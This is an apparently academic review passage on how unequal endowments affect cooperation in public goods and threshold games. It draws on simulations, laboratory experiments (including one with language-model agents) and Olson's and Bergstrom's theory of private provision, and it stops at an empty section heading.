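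In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove that when defectors earn more than cooperators, rules based purely on comparing players' current payoffs put an upper limit on how often players cooperate. The result holds for groups whose members can differ in every respect. Players can cooperate more often than this limit under introspection, or under a rule that compares their payoff with a personal target. In the paper's public goods game, players choose only whether to make a fixed contribution, whose size can differ between players.

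When endowments are unequal, an imitator can mistake wealth for a good strategy. If the rich player in a 99-to-1 pair gives one unit and the poor player gives nothing, the rich player ends up with 98.8 units and the poor player with 1.8 when r is 1.6. A poor player who copied the richer one would start giving, although they would lose 0.2 units by giving one. Imitation can therefore produce cooperation that neither player's interests support. In a climate model that Hauser and colleagues review, inequality promotes cooperation only if rich and poor players imitate each other.

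### When a weaker player can leave

A poor player paired with a rich one can only choose whether to cooperate, but in a larger population the poor player may be able to find another partner.

*Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulates 20 agents who compete over resources in pairs. In each round, every agent visits another, and each of the two chooses to be aggressive or to give way. If both give way, each gets 0.6. If only one is aggressive, that agent gets the maximum payoff of 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both are aggressive, the higher-ranked agent gets f and the other gets nothing, so f measures how much power is worth. The agents repeat choices that have earned them high payoffs, including whom to visit.

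Cooperation here means following a convention that avoids fights, such as hosts always giving way to visitors. When agents met at random, the highest-ranked ones began to ignore the convention once f reached 0.4, because they then did at least as well by fighting as by giving way. The convention collapsed at about f = 0.7, after which the top half of the population was always aggressive and the bottom half always gave way.

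When agents could choose whom to visit, most of them kept to the convention even at the highest values of f. At most about a fifth became bullies who were always aggressive, and the others learned not to visit them. Lower-ranked agents earned more than higher-ranked ones because they attracted more visitors. When rank depended on accumulated earnings, bullies also lost their rank. Popular agents rose, turned aggressive, lost their visitors and fell, and over time everyone earned the same.

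Avoidance works in this model because a host gains from every visit, getting 0.4 even when it gives way to an aggressive visitor. A bully without visitors therefore loses income, and a weak agent with many visitors does well. Each agent also has 19 possible partners, and bullies can't stop them from leaving. Foley and colleagues add that when agents are slow to change partners, a bully can stay dominant for so long that the cycle has no practical effect.

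A player with 99 units is in a much stronger position than these bullies, whose income comes entirely from dealing with others. In the linear game with r = 1.6, the rich player gains at most 0.75 units from stable cooperation with the poor player, and so would lose little if the poor player left. Leaving can still protect the poor player from bad terms if a better partner is available, but it puts little pressure on the rich player to offer better terms.

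### Wealth as a condition for taking part

In other models, players occupy fixed positions on a network and inequality develops as they play. Chen and Szolnoki (2016), in *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games*, placed players on a grid where they play public goods games with their neighbours, whom they sometimes copy. All start with the same wealth. Players pay a fee to take part in a game, and anyone whose wealth falls below a threshold has to sit out.

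Without the threshold, cooperators took over if players joined fewer than about 60 per cent of the games open to them, and died out if they joined more. With the threshold, cooperators could also survive at somewhat higher participation rates if the fee was neither too low nor too high. Defectors who ran out of people to exploit kept paying the fee until they were too poor to play. Cooperators next to them also became poor and formed a barrier that protected the wealthier cooperators behind them. When everyone started out very rich, nobody fell below the threshold, so it no longer helped cooperators.

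Here, wealth helps cooperation because it partly reflects how a player and their neighbours have behaved. An endowment of 99 units handed out at the start doesn't reflect anyone's behaviour. The result also depends on imitation, because a player who compared their own possible payoffs would stop giving. In a full group, each contribution returns less to the giver than they put in, and players can't make their giving depend on what others did before.

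### Language models as players

Researchers have also given unequal endowments to AI agents. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, had agents based on the language model GPT-4o mini play a single round in groups of three, with r at 1.6. In some groups all three agents had the same endowment of $20, $50 or $80, and in others there was one agent with each amount:

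| Endowment | Share given among equals | Share given in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 39% | 35% |
| $50 | 48% | 42% |
| $80 | 63% | 44% |

Only the drop for the richest agents was statistically distinguishable from chance, and that result was borderline. There were only five groups for each equal endowment, and the paper gives the number of mixed groups as ten in one place and five in another. The experiment also copies a published study of human players with the same three endowments, and that study may have been in the language model's training data.

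These agents contribute, whereas the self-interested players of the theory would give nothing in a single round. At the average contributions in the mixed groups, the richest agent ends up with about $78.50, slightly less than the $80 it would have had if nobody gave, while the poorest goes from $20 to about $47.

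## Repeated public goods experiments with unequal endowments

When endowments are split 75–25 and both players are equally productive, simulated learners mostly end up defecting, even though patient players could sustain full cooperation. People who play the same game for money contribute about half of their endowments, far less than people contribute when endowments are equal.

### Pairs with a three-to-one split

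Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and matched them in pairs. Both players knew both endowments and both productivities, which stayed the same throughout. In each round, they chose at the same time how many tokens to give, then saw what each had given and earned. After 20 rounds, each further round followed with a probability of one half. Players received a dollar for taking part and another for every 800 tokens they earned, which added $1.70 on average. Of the 218 pairs, 203 finished the game, with these results over the first 20 rounds:

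| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Share of all tokens given | Surplus per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3 |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4 |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8 |
| Aligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 73.5% | 55.1 |
| Misaligned inequality | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 45.5% | 23.1 |

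Unequal endowments cut giving by about a third when the players were equally productive. When the rich player was also the more productive one, pairs gave as much as equal pairs and produced the largest surplus, because most of their tokens earned the higher return.

Equilibrium theory predicts this order. Aligned pairs can sustain full cooperation with a continuation probability of only 0.23, equally productive 75–25 pairs need at least 0.75, and misaligned pairs can't sustain it at any probability. Yet the equally productive and misaligned pairs gave nearly the same amount. One reason may be that the chance of another round after the 20th was only 0.5, too low for either kind of pair to sustain full cooperation.

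Most of the surplus went to the poor players. In the pairs with unequal endowments and equal productivities, the rich player contributed 47 per cent of their tokens and the poor player 54 per cent. The rich player ended an average round with 78.8 tokens, only 3.8 more than they started with, while the poor player went from 25 tokens to 50.6. The poor player therefore received 87 per cent of the surplus. In the aligned and misaligned pairs, the poor player received 83 and 80 per cent.

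Giving changed significantly over time only in pairs with unequal endowments and equal productivities, where it fell from 54 per cent of all tokens in the first five rounds to 44 per cent in the last five.

To see whether players reciprocated, Hauser and colleagues counted how often each player gave at least as large a fraction of their endowment as their partner had given in the round before. Players usually did so in 70 to 90 per cent of rounds, although this also counts pairs in which both players keep giving nothing. Rich players in misaligned pairs, however, did so only 45 per cent of the time. They often gave the same number of tokens as their partner instead. In 12.4 per cent of rounds, both players gave exactly 25 tokens, which was everything the poor player had and a third of what the rich player had.

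The payoffs show why a rich player might prefer this. If both give everything, each ends up with 72.5 tokens, a loss of 2.5 for the rich player. If both give 25, the rich player ends up with 90 and the poor player with 40, a gain of 15 for each.

### The same game in Beijing

Wang and colleagues ran the same five treatments with students in a computer laboratory at Beijing Normal University. These were part of a set of 16 treatments with more than 1,600 participants. Equal partners had 24 units each per round, and unequal partners had 36 and 12. Everyone played twice, once in each role, with a new partner the second time.

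The results were similar. Pairs gave about 70 per cent of their endowments under full equality, unequal productivities and aligned inequality. They gave significantly less in the other two treatments, and least under misaligned inequality, at about 55 per cent. Aligned pairs again produced the largest surplus and misaligned pairs the smallest. In all three treatments with unequal endowments, the players' payoffs were less unequal than their endowments.

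The treatments differed more in how often both players gave everything. This happened in 43.5 per cent of rounds in aligned pairs, 26.1 per cent when only the endowments differed and 18.3 per cent in misaligned pairs. The last figure is surprisingly high for self-interested players, because the rich player in a misaligned pair ends up with 34.8 units when both give everything, instead of the 36 they could have kept.

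To explain such choices, Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model to the data. Its simulated players respond to what their partner gave in the last round, and they dislike unequal contributions. A player's utility is

payoff − a · |c₁ − c₂| / e_max − b · |c₁/e₁ − c₂/e₂|

where e_max is the larger endowment. The number a measures how much players mind giving different amounts, and b how much they mind giving different fractions. For the linear game, the best fit was a = 0 and b = 14, so players seemed to care about equal fractions and hardly at all about equal amounts. Reciprocity was also necessary. Without it, the model couldn't account for how much people gave, which makes sense because two players who both give nothing are also giving equal fractions.

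A value of 14 is a strong preference. At a productivity of 1.6, a player with 36 units loses 7.2 units by giving everything, but if their partner has given everything, giving nothing feels as bad as losing 14. The fitted player would therefore match their partner even in a single-round game.

The same would be true if 48 units were split 99 to 1. Giving everything would reduce the rich player's payoff by 9.5 units, which is still less than 14. In the model, the rich player would therefore copy whatever fraction the poor player gave, and would end up about nine units worse off under full cooperation than alone. Wang and colleagues don't apply their model to such a pair, and experiments with more unequal groups suggest that the preference doesn't hold when matching fractions means losing this much.

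### When the shared good needs a minimum contribution

Aligned inequality was an advantage in the linear game, but Wang and colleagues found that it was a disadvantage in a threshold game. In that game, each player received 20 units if the pair's contributions, weighted by productivity, reached half of the highest possible total, and nothing extra otherwise.

Suppose the players have 36 and 12 units and are equally productive, so that the target is 24. They could each give half of their endowment, 18 and 6 units, and the rich player would gain 2 units and the poor player 14. Or they could each give 12 and both gain 8, but the poor player would have to contribute their whole endowment. Both arrangements are equilibria and both are fair in some sense, so each player can reasonably argue for the one that suits them better.

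Pairs with unequal endowments reached the target less often than pairs with equal endowments, whichever player was more productive. They did especially badly in the early rounds, when many gave too little to reach the target or more than they needed. The most common solution in every treatment was for each player to give half.

Giving half each was slightly wasteful in aligned pairs, where the rich player was three times as productive. It took 24 units from the pair, while the rich player could reach the target alone with 20. Many rich players did so, although they ended up no better off than if nobody had given anything, because the reward was also 20 units.

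Reciprocity mattered little in the threshold games, where the researchers found a weak or even negative link between one player's contribution and the other's next one. In a linear game, a player who gives more encourages the other to do the same. In a threshold game, giving more also reduces the amount the other player needs to give to reach the threshold.

The fitted model also worked less well for the threshold game. Many combinations of a and b fitted the threshold data about equally well, and all of them gave some weight to both equal amounts and equal fractions. A single combination for both kinds of game fitted less well and overestimated the success of unequal pairs in the threshold game.

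Wang and colleagues also tested groups of four, with two rich and two poor members. In the linear game, aligned groups again produced the largest surplus, although they gave no more than misaligned or equal groups. In the threshold game, groups with unequal endowments kept missing the target through all 20 rounds.

### Partners who differ in more than money

A smaller difference in endowments may not reduce cooperation at all. Battiston, Gamba and Harrison (2024), in *My Poor(er) Friend*, had 224 students in Pisa and Milan play 15 rounds in pairs, with endowments of €5 or €10 and a productivity of 1.5. Partners with different endowments gave about 5 percentage points more than partners with equal ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The data cannot rule out a drop of a few points, but they do rule out one as large as the 23-point drop in Hauser and colleagues' experiment.

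The smaller ratio is one possible reason. Another is that everyone in this experiment knew that some participants had €5 and others €10, even if their own partner had the same amount. The equal pairs were therefore more exposed to inequality than equal pairs usually are.

The researchers also divided the students at random into two teams, which competed in a trivia quiz before the game. Being on different teams had little effect by itself on how much partners gave. But partners who differed in both team and endowment gave about 21 percentage points less than partners who had both in common. The drop was concentrated among the rich players. Battiston and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to cooperate if they share at least one trait.

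All the pairs that differed in both wealth and team came from sessions in which the players knew that one team was rich and the other poor. The result may therefore depend on wealth following group lines, as it often does outside the laboratory. The effect is still large, given that players had belonged to their teams for only a few minutes.

### Larger groups

Most experiments on unequal endowments use groups of three or more. This makes reciprocity harder, because a player who stops giving in order to punish one free-rider also hurts everyone else.

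Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, combined individual decisions from 24 published experiments that used the linear public goods game. The data cover 7,650 participants in groups of three to five. Groups with equal endowments contributed 58.6 per cent of their total endowment on average, compared with 45.6 per cent for groups with unequal endowments.

The rich accounted for most of the difference. Members of equal groups gave 58 per cent of their own endowments. In unequal groups, players with no more than the median endowment gave 55 per cent, which is not significantly different, and those above the median gave only 43 per cent. The gap between rich and poor also grew with the Gini coefficient. From a statistical model that adjusts for features such as group size and marginal per capita return, Suchon and Théroude predict these relative contributions:

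| Gini coefficient of endowments | Poor players give | Rich players give |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 56% | 53% |
| 0.13 | 55% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 41% |
| 0.45 | 51% | 31% |

The prediction for very unequal groups in the last row is uncertain because it depends heavily on one experiment, the only one of the 24 with an average Gini coefficient above 0.33. Participants were randomly assigned to treatments within experiments, but levels of inequality were not randomly assigned across experiments, so other differences between studies could explain part of the trend, despite the adjustments.

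The gap in giving between rich and poor players developed over time. In the first round, its size did not depend on the level of inequality. This suggests that the rich cut back in response to what happens during the game, rather than planning from the start to give less.

### Is it being rich, or being richer than the others?

Rich players differ from members of equal groups in two ways. They have more than the people they play with, and often they simply have more money. Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and Stoddard (2016), in *Endowment inequality in public goods games*, separated the two by giving some groups of three equal endowments of 20, 50 or 80 tokens and others one of each:

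| Endowment | Share given in equal groups | Share given in unequal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% | 49% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 51% | 33% |

An endowment of 80 tokens made players less generous only when others in their group had fewer. The difference between equal and unequal groups was greatest in the first five rounds, when players with 80 tokens gave 63 per cent in equal groups and 32 per cent in unequal ones. Over the whole game, the difference in averages could be due to chance, but a regression on the individual decisions shows clearly lower contributions in unequal groups.

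The pattern was similar when the researchers scaled all three endowments down or up by the same factor. With 8, 20 and 32 tokens, the poor gave 44 per cent and the rich gave 23 per cent. With 32, 80 and 128 tokens, the poor gave 43 per cent and the rich gave 18 per cent.

### Why the rich give a smaller share

Rich players do the opposite of what *inequality aversion* predicts. This popular explanation of generosity in experiments is the idea that people dislike earning much more or much less than others.

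In the linear game, everyone receives the same amount from the common product, so any difference in payoffs comes from what the players keep. Suppose two players have 75 and 25 tokens and the poor player gives half, keeping 12.5. For equal payoffs, the rich player would also have to keep 12.5 and give 62.5, or 83 per cent. A rich player who disliked inequality would therefore give a larger fraction than the poor player. In the pooled data, the rich give a smaller fraction, so Suchon and Théroude reject inequality aversion as the main motive.

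They propose *conditional cooperation* instead, meaning that people want to give about as much as they expect others to give. In their model, a player cares about money but also dislikes departing from the fraction that others are expected to give. If s is the fraction the player gives and ŝ the fraction they expect from others, the player's utility is

money − w · (s − ŝ)²

where w measures how strongly they want to conform. Another percentage point costs a player with a larger endowment more money, but does just as much to bring them into line with the others. The best choice is

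s = ŝ − (1 − r/n) · e / (2w)

so everyone gives somewhat less than they expect of others, and the shortfall grows with the endowment e.

Suppose r/n is 0.5, w is 100 and everyone expects the others to give 60 per cent. A player with 20 tokens then gives 55 per cent, a shortfall of 5 percentage points from that expectation, and a player with 80 tokens gives 40 per cent, a shortfall of 20 points. If the endowments change to 10 and 90, the shortfalls become 2.5 and 22.5 points. If expectations also fall to 57.5 per cent, the poor player still gives 55 per cent, while the rich player gives 35 per cent. This matches the pooled data, in which the rich cut back as inequality grows and the poor hardly change.

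The match depends on expectations falling as inequality rises. Suchon and Théroude consider this natural and cite earlier experiments that support it, but they have no data on expectations from the 24 studies.

The results of Hargreaves Heap and colleagues are a more serious problem for the model, which implies that people with larger endowments give smaller fractions even in equal groups, since giving costs them more. In their equal groups, players with 80 tokens gave at least as large a fraction as those with 20. The model could be repaired by assuming that people judge the cost of giving by comparing themselves with the rest of their group, but the explanation would then depend on relative position, which the model as written leaves out.

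Another explanation is that rich players notice how little they gain from full cooperation. In the groups with 20, 50 and 80 tokens, the productivity was 1.5, so if everybody gives everything, each member ends up with 75 tokens. The poor and middle players gain but the richest loses 5, which is a good reason for the rich player alone to hold back.

### A member with more than everyone else combined

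Keser, Markstädter and colleagues (2013) created a much clearer conflict of this kind in *Rich man and Lazarus*. Their 108 students in Göttingen played 25 rounds in groups of four, with a productivity of 2. Each group had 60 tokens per round, split equally in some groups, 10, 15, 15 and 20 in others, and 8, 8, 8 and 36 in the rest.

The mildly unequal groups gave 55 per cent of their tokens, about the same as the equal groups, and the fractions that richer and poorer members gave did not differ significantly. The very unequal groups gave 37 per cent. Their poor members gave 60 per cent of their endowments, while the rich member gave 21 per cent.

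In tokens, however, the rich member's average contribution was 7.6 and a poor member's was 4.8, and the difference was not statistically significant. Keser and colleagues believe that these groups had a different idea of fairness, in which everybody should give the same amount. The payoffs, counted in tokens, make this easy to understand:

| | Rich member ends with | Each poor member ends with |
|---|---|---|
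| Nobody gives | 36 | 8 |
| Everybody gives everything | 30 | 30 |
| Everybody gives 8 | 44 | 16 |
| Average in the experiment | 39.4 | 14.2 |

The rich member would lose 6 tokens under full cooperation, but everyone would gain if each member gave 8. In half of the groups, the rich member never gave more than about 8. In the other half, the rich member started far higher, dropped to about 8 after a few rounds and stayed there. Keser and colleagues think the rich members who cut back were angry that the poor members weren't giving everything they had.

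The rich members also tended to raise their contribution after giving fewer tokens than the average and to lower it after giving more. They did not respond in this way to differences in the fraction of endowment contributed, although all the other kinds of player did.

Reciprocity could have supported larger contributions from the rich. In an open-ended version of this game with very patient players, a rich member could contribute as many as 24 tokens in return for everything the three poor members had, and still do no worse than alone. Rich members in the actual groups settled at about a third of what the poor could in principle enforce. Equal contributions are easier to agree on and still leave the rich member with a substantial gain.

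### How close each experiment comes to the limit

For equally productive players, the largest share of the endowment that one player can hold under full cooperation approaches r/n as the players become more patient. Comparing each experiment with this limit explains more than the Gini coefficient does. *Does reducing inequality increase cooperation?* (Ramalingam and Stoddard, 2021) includes a design exactly at the limit. Groups of four had 20, 20, 80 and 80 tokens and a productivity of 1.6, so full cooperation would leave everyone with 80.

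The table orders the designs by how far the richest player's share is below or above the limit. The pairs come from Hauser and colleagues.

| Endowments | Gini | Richest player's share | Limit | Rich gave | Poor gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 25 (aligned) | 0.25 | 75% | 93% | 73% | 74% |
| 10, 15, 15, 20 | 0.13 | 33% | 50% | 57% | 63% |
| 75, 25 (equally productive) | 0.25 | 75% | 80% | 47% | 54% |
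| 20, 20, 80, 80 | 0.30 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 51% |
| 75, 25 (misaligned) | 0.25 | 75% | 73% | 40% | 63% |
| 20, 50, 80 | 0.27 | 53% | 50% | 33% | 49% |
| 8, 8, 8, 36 | 0.35 | 60% | 50% | 21% | 60% |

The rich gave 47 to 73 per cent in the three designs below the limit, and 20 to 40 per cent in the four at or beyond it. The three pairs have the same Gini coefficient, but their rich players gave from 40 to 73 per cent. The poor gave about half or more in every design, with no obvious connection to the limit.

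Seven designs are too few to be conclusive, especially since they also differ in group size and in what players could see. In two designs, players learned only their group's total contribution. But the pattern makes sense if many rich players want to cooperate as long as they profit from it. In all seven designs, the average rich player ended up with more than their endowment, even when full cooperation would have left them with less.

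Wang and colleagues used the same three-to-one ratio and the same productivities, so their pairs have the same limits. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the rich player held 67 per cent of the pair's endowment, the limit was 75 per cent, and the Gini coefficient was 0.17.

### Punishment, earned endowments and redistribution

In some of the pooled experiments, players could pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. This kind of punishment usually increases cooperation, and Suchon and Théroude estimate that it raised contributions in unequal groups by about 16 percentage points.

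It did not stop inequality from reducing them. The table shows how much each group's relative contribution changes, in percentage points, when the Gini coefficient rises by 0.1:

| | Poor players | Rich players |
|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| With punishment | −4.3 | −5.9 |
| Endowments assigned by the experimenter | +1.7 | −2.3 |
| Endowments earned earlier in the experiment | −4.4 | −6.3 |

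With punishment, the gap in giving between rich and poor grows more slowly as inequality rises, and the evidence that it grows at all is weaker. This is because the poor also give less, while the rich cut back about as much as they do without punishment.

Similarly, the poor in these data give less as inequality rises if players earned their endowments, and slightly more if they did not. One might expect the poor to cooperate more when wealth is earned, because people often accept inequality more readily if it reflects effort or skill. However, only six experiments had punishment and only six had earned endowments, so the differences may come from other features of those studies.

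Removing the inequality later may not raise contributions. Ramalingam and Stoddard had groups of four play 20 rounds with endowments of 20, 20, 80 and 80 tokens, then gave every member 50 tokens for another 20 rounds. These groups contributed 49 of their 200 tokens before the change and 44 after it. Groups that were equal from the start contributed 108 in the first 20 rounds and 78 in the last 20.

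The formerly rich gave about a fifth of their endowment both before and after their endowments changed. The formerly poor had been giving 40 per cent, but now gave only 24 per cent, about the same as the formerly rich. Raising the poor to 80 tokens without taking anything from the rich hardly changed the fraction that groups gave. They gave 66 of their 320 tokens, instead of 44 of 200.

In the second part, these groups had the same endowments as groups that cooperated much more, so the difference must come from their history. One would expect this in a game with many equilibria, where people used to giving little may continue after the original reason has gone. Ramalingam and Stoddard also tested the reverse change. Groups that started equal and became unequal began to cooperate less, so the habit of cooperating seems easier to lose than the habit of holding back.

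### From three to one to 99 to 1

None of these experiments comes close to a 99-to-1 split. In the pairs, the richer player holds at most 75 per cent of the initial endowment, just below the limit of 80 per cent for a productivity of 1.6.

For a given Gini coefficient, the largest share that the richest member can hold is smaller in a larger group. The highest coefficient in the pooled data is 0.51, slightly above the 0.49 of a pair with a 99-to-1 split. But with a coefficient of 0.51, the richest member can hold at most 84 per cent of the endowment in a group of three and 76 per cent in a group of four.

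Applying the pooled results to a 99-to-1 pair would therefore be a mistake. At a coefficient of 0.49, Suchon and Théroude's estimates imply that the rich player gives about 28 per cent and the poor player about 50 per cent. With a productivity of 1.6, the rich player would put in 28 units, receive less than half a unit of benefit from the poor player's contribution, and end each round with about 94 units instead of 99. The average rich player did not lose money in any of the seven designs above, and there is little reason to think people would accept such a loss round after round.

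Keser and colleagues' very unequal groups are a better guide because, as in a 99-to-1 pair, full cooperation would cost the rich player money. If a 99-to-1 pair behaved the same way, the rich player would contribute about as much as the poor player's single unit, and the surplus would be only 1.2 units.

Even this is uncertain, because the rich player would have so little to gain. When everyone gives 8 tokens in Keser and colleagues' game, the rich member's payoff rises by 22 per cent. When endowments are split 99 to 1 and each player gives one unit, the rich player's payoff rises by 0.6 per cent. Some rich players might not bother to track what the poor player does, and might give nothing.

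Other rich players might give more than reciprocity could enforce, because giving would reduce their payoff so little. If the poor player gives one unit and the rich player gives five, the rich player ends up with 98.8 units, 0.2 less than if neither had given. The poor player ends up with 4.8 instead of 1. Suchon and Théroude suggest that extreme inequality may lead people to think about distribution instead of reciprocity. A rich player who thought this way would be deciding how much to give to someone poorer, and the poor player's contribution might hardly matter to that decision.

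## Shared goods the rich player would pay for alone

In the linear public goods game, the rich player loses on every unit they give, so a self-interested rich player gives only if the poor player can repay them. But many shared goods are worth it to the rich player even if they pay alone. Someone who owns 99 fields beside a river may build a flood bank even if a neighbour with one field pays nothing, because saving the 99 fields is worth the cost. With goods like this, concentrating wealth in one player can increase the two players' combined payoff.

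### The great and the small

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a common interest don't automatically act on it, because each would prefer the others to pay. He called a group *privileged* if at least one member would gain more from the shared good than it costs to provide. That member has a reason to pay for all of it.

Suppose the flood bank costs 12 units and saves crops worth 0.2 units per field. The large landowner, with 99 fields, would save 19.8 units of crops and so would build it alone. The small landowner, with one field, would save 0.2 units without paying anything. If each owned 50 fields, each would save only 10 units, so neither would build the bank alone, even though it would save 20 units in total.

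Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". The large landowner still ends up 7.8 units better off, so "exploitation" here means only that the small landowner's share of the cost is smaller than their share of the benefit.

### How much of the good the rich player buys

People can buy more or less of many shared goods, such as street lighting, whereas a flood bank is either built or not. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, studied a general model in which each person divides their money between private consumption and a shared good. Under very weak assumptions, the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium so, unlike in a repeated game, the players can't get stuck in a worse one.

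Take two players with a total endowment of 100 units. Each has the utility

ln(x) + ln(G)

where x is the player's private consumption and G is everything the two players give to the shared good. Another unit of private consumption adds about 1/x to a player's utility, and another unit of the shared good adds about 1/G. A player therefore keeps giving until their private consumption has fallen to the level of G, and gives nothing if it is already below that.

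With 50 units each, both players give. Their two private consumptions and the shared good must all be equal and add up to 100, so each is 33.3. Other splits give these results:

| Rich player's endowment | Poor player's endowment | Rich player gives | Poor player gives | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 60 | 40 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
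| 80 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 99 | 1 | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |

The efficient amount is 50, however the players split the endowment. A player with private consumption x would give up x/G units of it for one more unit of the good. Each unit of the good takes one unit of private consumption to provide, so the pair should add to the good until these two amounts sum to 1, which happens when G equals their combined private consumption. Equal players provide well under 50 because each ignores the benefit to the other. At 99 to 1, the rich player receives so much of the benefit that ignoring the rest hardly reduces the amount provided.

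The shared good stays at 33.3 in the first three rows, an example of the *neutrality* result that Warr (1983) proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*. If 10 units move from one of two equal players to the other, the player who gains them contributes 10 more and the player who loses them contributes 10 less. Both still consume 33.3 units, so neither is better or worse off.

Warr's proof allows people to have different tastes. Each contributor's private consumption depends only on prices and the amount of the shared good. Adding up everyone's budgets therefore gives an equation that contains total income and the total amount of the good, but not individual incomes. In the example, each player's private consumption equals G, so 2G + G = 100, regardless of who owned the 100 units.

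The result holds only if everyone affected by the redistribution was already contributing and nobody loses more than they were giving. Bergstrom and colleagues show that larger redistributions can change who contributes and therefore how much of the good is provided. In the example, the result stops applying once one player holds two thirds of the endowment and the other gives nothing. Beyond that point, each further unit moved to the rich player adds half a unit to the shared good.

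In a laboratory test, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* found that unexpectedly redistributing income within a group didn't change the group's total contribution, whether it made incomes more equal or less equal. However, individual players adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts.

### Whether this is cooperation

The poor player benefits from having a rich neighbour. Alone with one unit, they would spend half of it on the good and consume the other half. Next to the rich player, they consume their whole unit and enjoy 49.5 units of the good, which makes them as well off as someone living alone with about 14 units. The rich player is exactly as well off as they would be alone. The poor player would still be better off under an equal split, where they would consume 33.3 units instead of one.

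The arrangement is stable, and the players don't need a history of trust to reach it. But the rich player gives 49.5 units regardless of what the poor player does, so the two aren't exchanging anything, and "provision" is a more accurate term than "cooperation".

It also means the pair can gain very little by cooperating. If two equal players agreed to give 25 units each, instead of 16.7, each would gain the equivalent of a 12.5 per cent increase in private consumption. If the 99-to-1 pair agreed to raise the good from 49.5 to 50 units and the poor player took the entire gain, that gain would be equivalent to only a 0.5 per cent increase in the poor player's consumption.

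Some efficient agreements would even leave the poor player worse off. In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, each person pays a personal price for each unit of the good, with the prices set so that everyone wants the same amount. In the example, the rich player pays 0.99 per unit, the poor player pays 0.01, and both want 50 units. Each gives half of their endowment, so the poor player's consumption falls from 1 to 0.5, while the amount of the shared good rises only from 49.5 to 50.

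Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004) find that everyone gains from moving to a Lindahl equilibrium if incomes are not too unequal or there are many countries. In the two-player example, the poor player gains only if they hold more than about 44 per cent of the endowment. Proportional giving is therefore unacceptable to the poor player when the rich player holds nearly all the endowment. In the linear game with a 99-to-1 split, it is the rich player who finds it unacceptable.

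The rich player can do little to make the poor player pay. A threat to stop giving would be hard to believe, because the rich player wants the good for themselves and the poor player has only one unit to offer. But the poor player has no control over which good the rich player provides, or how much of it.

### When failure costs everyone

Wealth can have a similar effect in threshold games if richer players have more to lose. Suppose the 99-to-1 pair has a 50% chance of losing everything they have left unless their contributions reach 40 units. A rich player who cares only about their average payoff would pay up to 49.5 units to remove this risk, so they pay the 40 units and keep 59. The poor player keeps their single unit.

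With 50 units each, neither player would pay more than 25, so they need each other to reach the target. They could reach it by giving 20 each, but a player who expects the other to give nothing does best by giving nothing too. The inequality removes this problem by making one player willing to pay the whole cost.

Simulations of climate policy show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality*, rich players cooperate most of the time. Poor players cooperate less, especially if players copy only others of the same wealth.

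In most experiments on threshold games with a shared risk, each player can give only a limited amount per round, so no rich player can reach the target alone. These experiments mainly test whether rich and poor players can agree on who pays. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the usual design in 2008 as the *collective-risk social dilemma*, a simplified model of climate change. Six players each receive €40 and can give €0, €2 or €4 in each of 10 rounds. If the group gives at least €120 in total, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, they may lose it.

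### Rich players who start behind on payments

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran this game with 240 students in Magdeburg and a 50 per cent risk of loss. A computer made the decisions in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it contributed €2 per round from each player's money. In unequal groups, it contributed €4 per round from each of three players and nothing from the other three. Every group entered the fourth round with €36 in its account, but the unequal groups had three poor players with €28 left and three rich players with €40. The researchers meant this to resemble a world in which rich countries have caused more of the past emissions.

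In some groups, players could also announce how much they planned to give, once after the third round and again after the seventh. These pledges weren't binding. The table shows how many groups reached the target:

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each cell, the drop from five to two could easily be due to chance. The rise from two to six is also only weak evidence that pledges help, although the pledges were surprisingly accurate. In the last three rounds, unequal groups gave an average of €31.80 after pledging €32.60. Unequal groups that failed without pledges had contributed €15 more than the equal groups that failed.

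Unequal groups might find it hard to agree because the rich and the poor gain from different ways of splitting the payments. If everybody gives €2 in each remaining round, a rich player ends up with €26 and a poor player with €14. If nobody gives, they average €20 and €14 because of the risk of loss. Equal payments thus gain the rich €6 on average and the poor nothing. If the rich instead pay about €20 and the poor about €8, everyone ends up with about €20, so the poor gain the €6 instead of the rich.

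Successful groups came close to the second arrangement. Over the whole game, including the first three rounds, rich and poor players in these groups both gave about €20. In failing groups, the rich gave €12.83 and the poor €18.17. The computer had made €12 of the poor players' contributions in both kinds of group, so the poor chose to give about €8 in successful groups and €6 in failing ones. That is a difference of about €2, compared with about €7 among the rich.

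In the fourth round, rich players were already giving more in groups that later succeeded (€3.17 on average) than in groups that failed (€2.06). Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive. That is plausible, since other players could see these contributions, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to give early, so the more cooperative groups may have had more generous rich players from the start.

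### Richer players with more at stake

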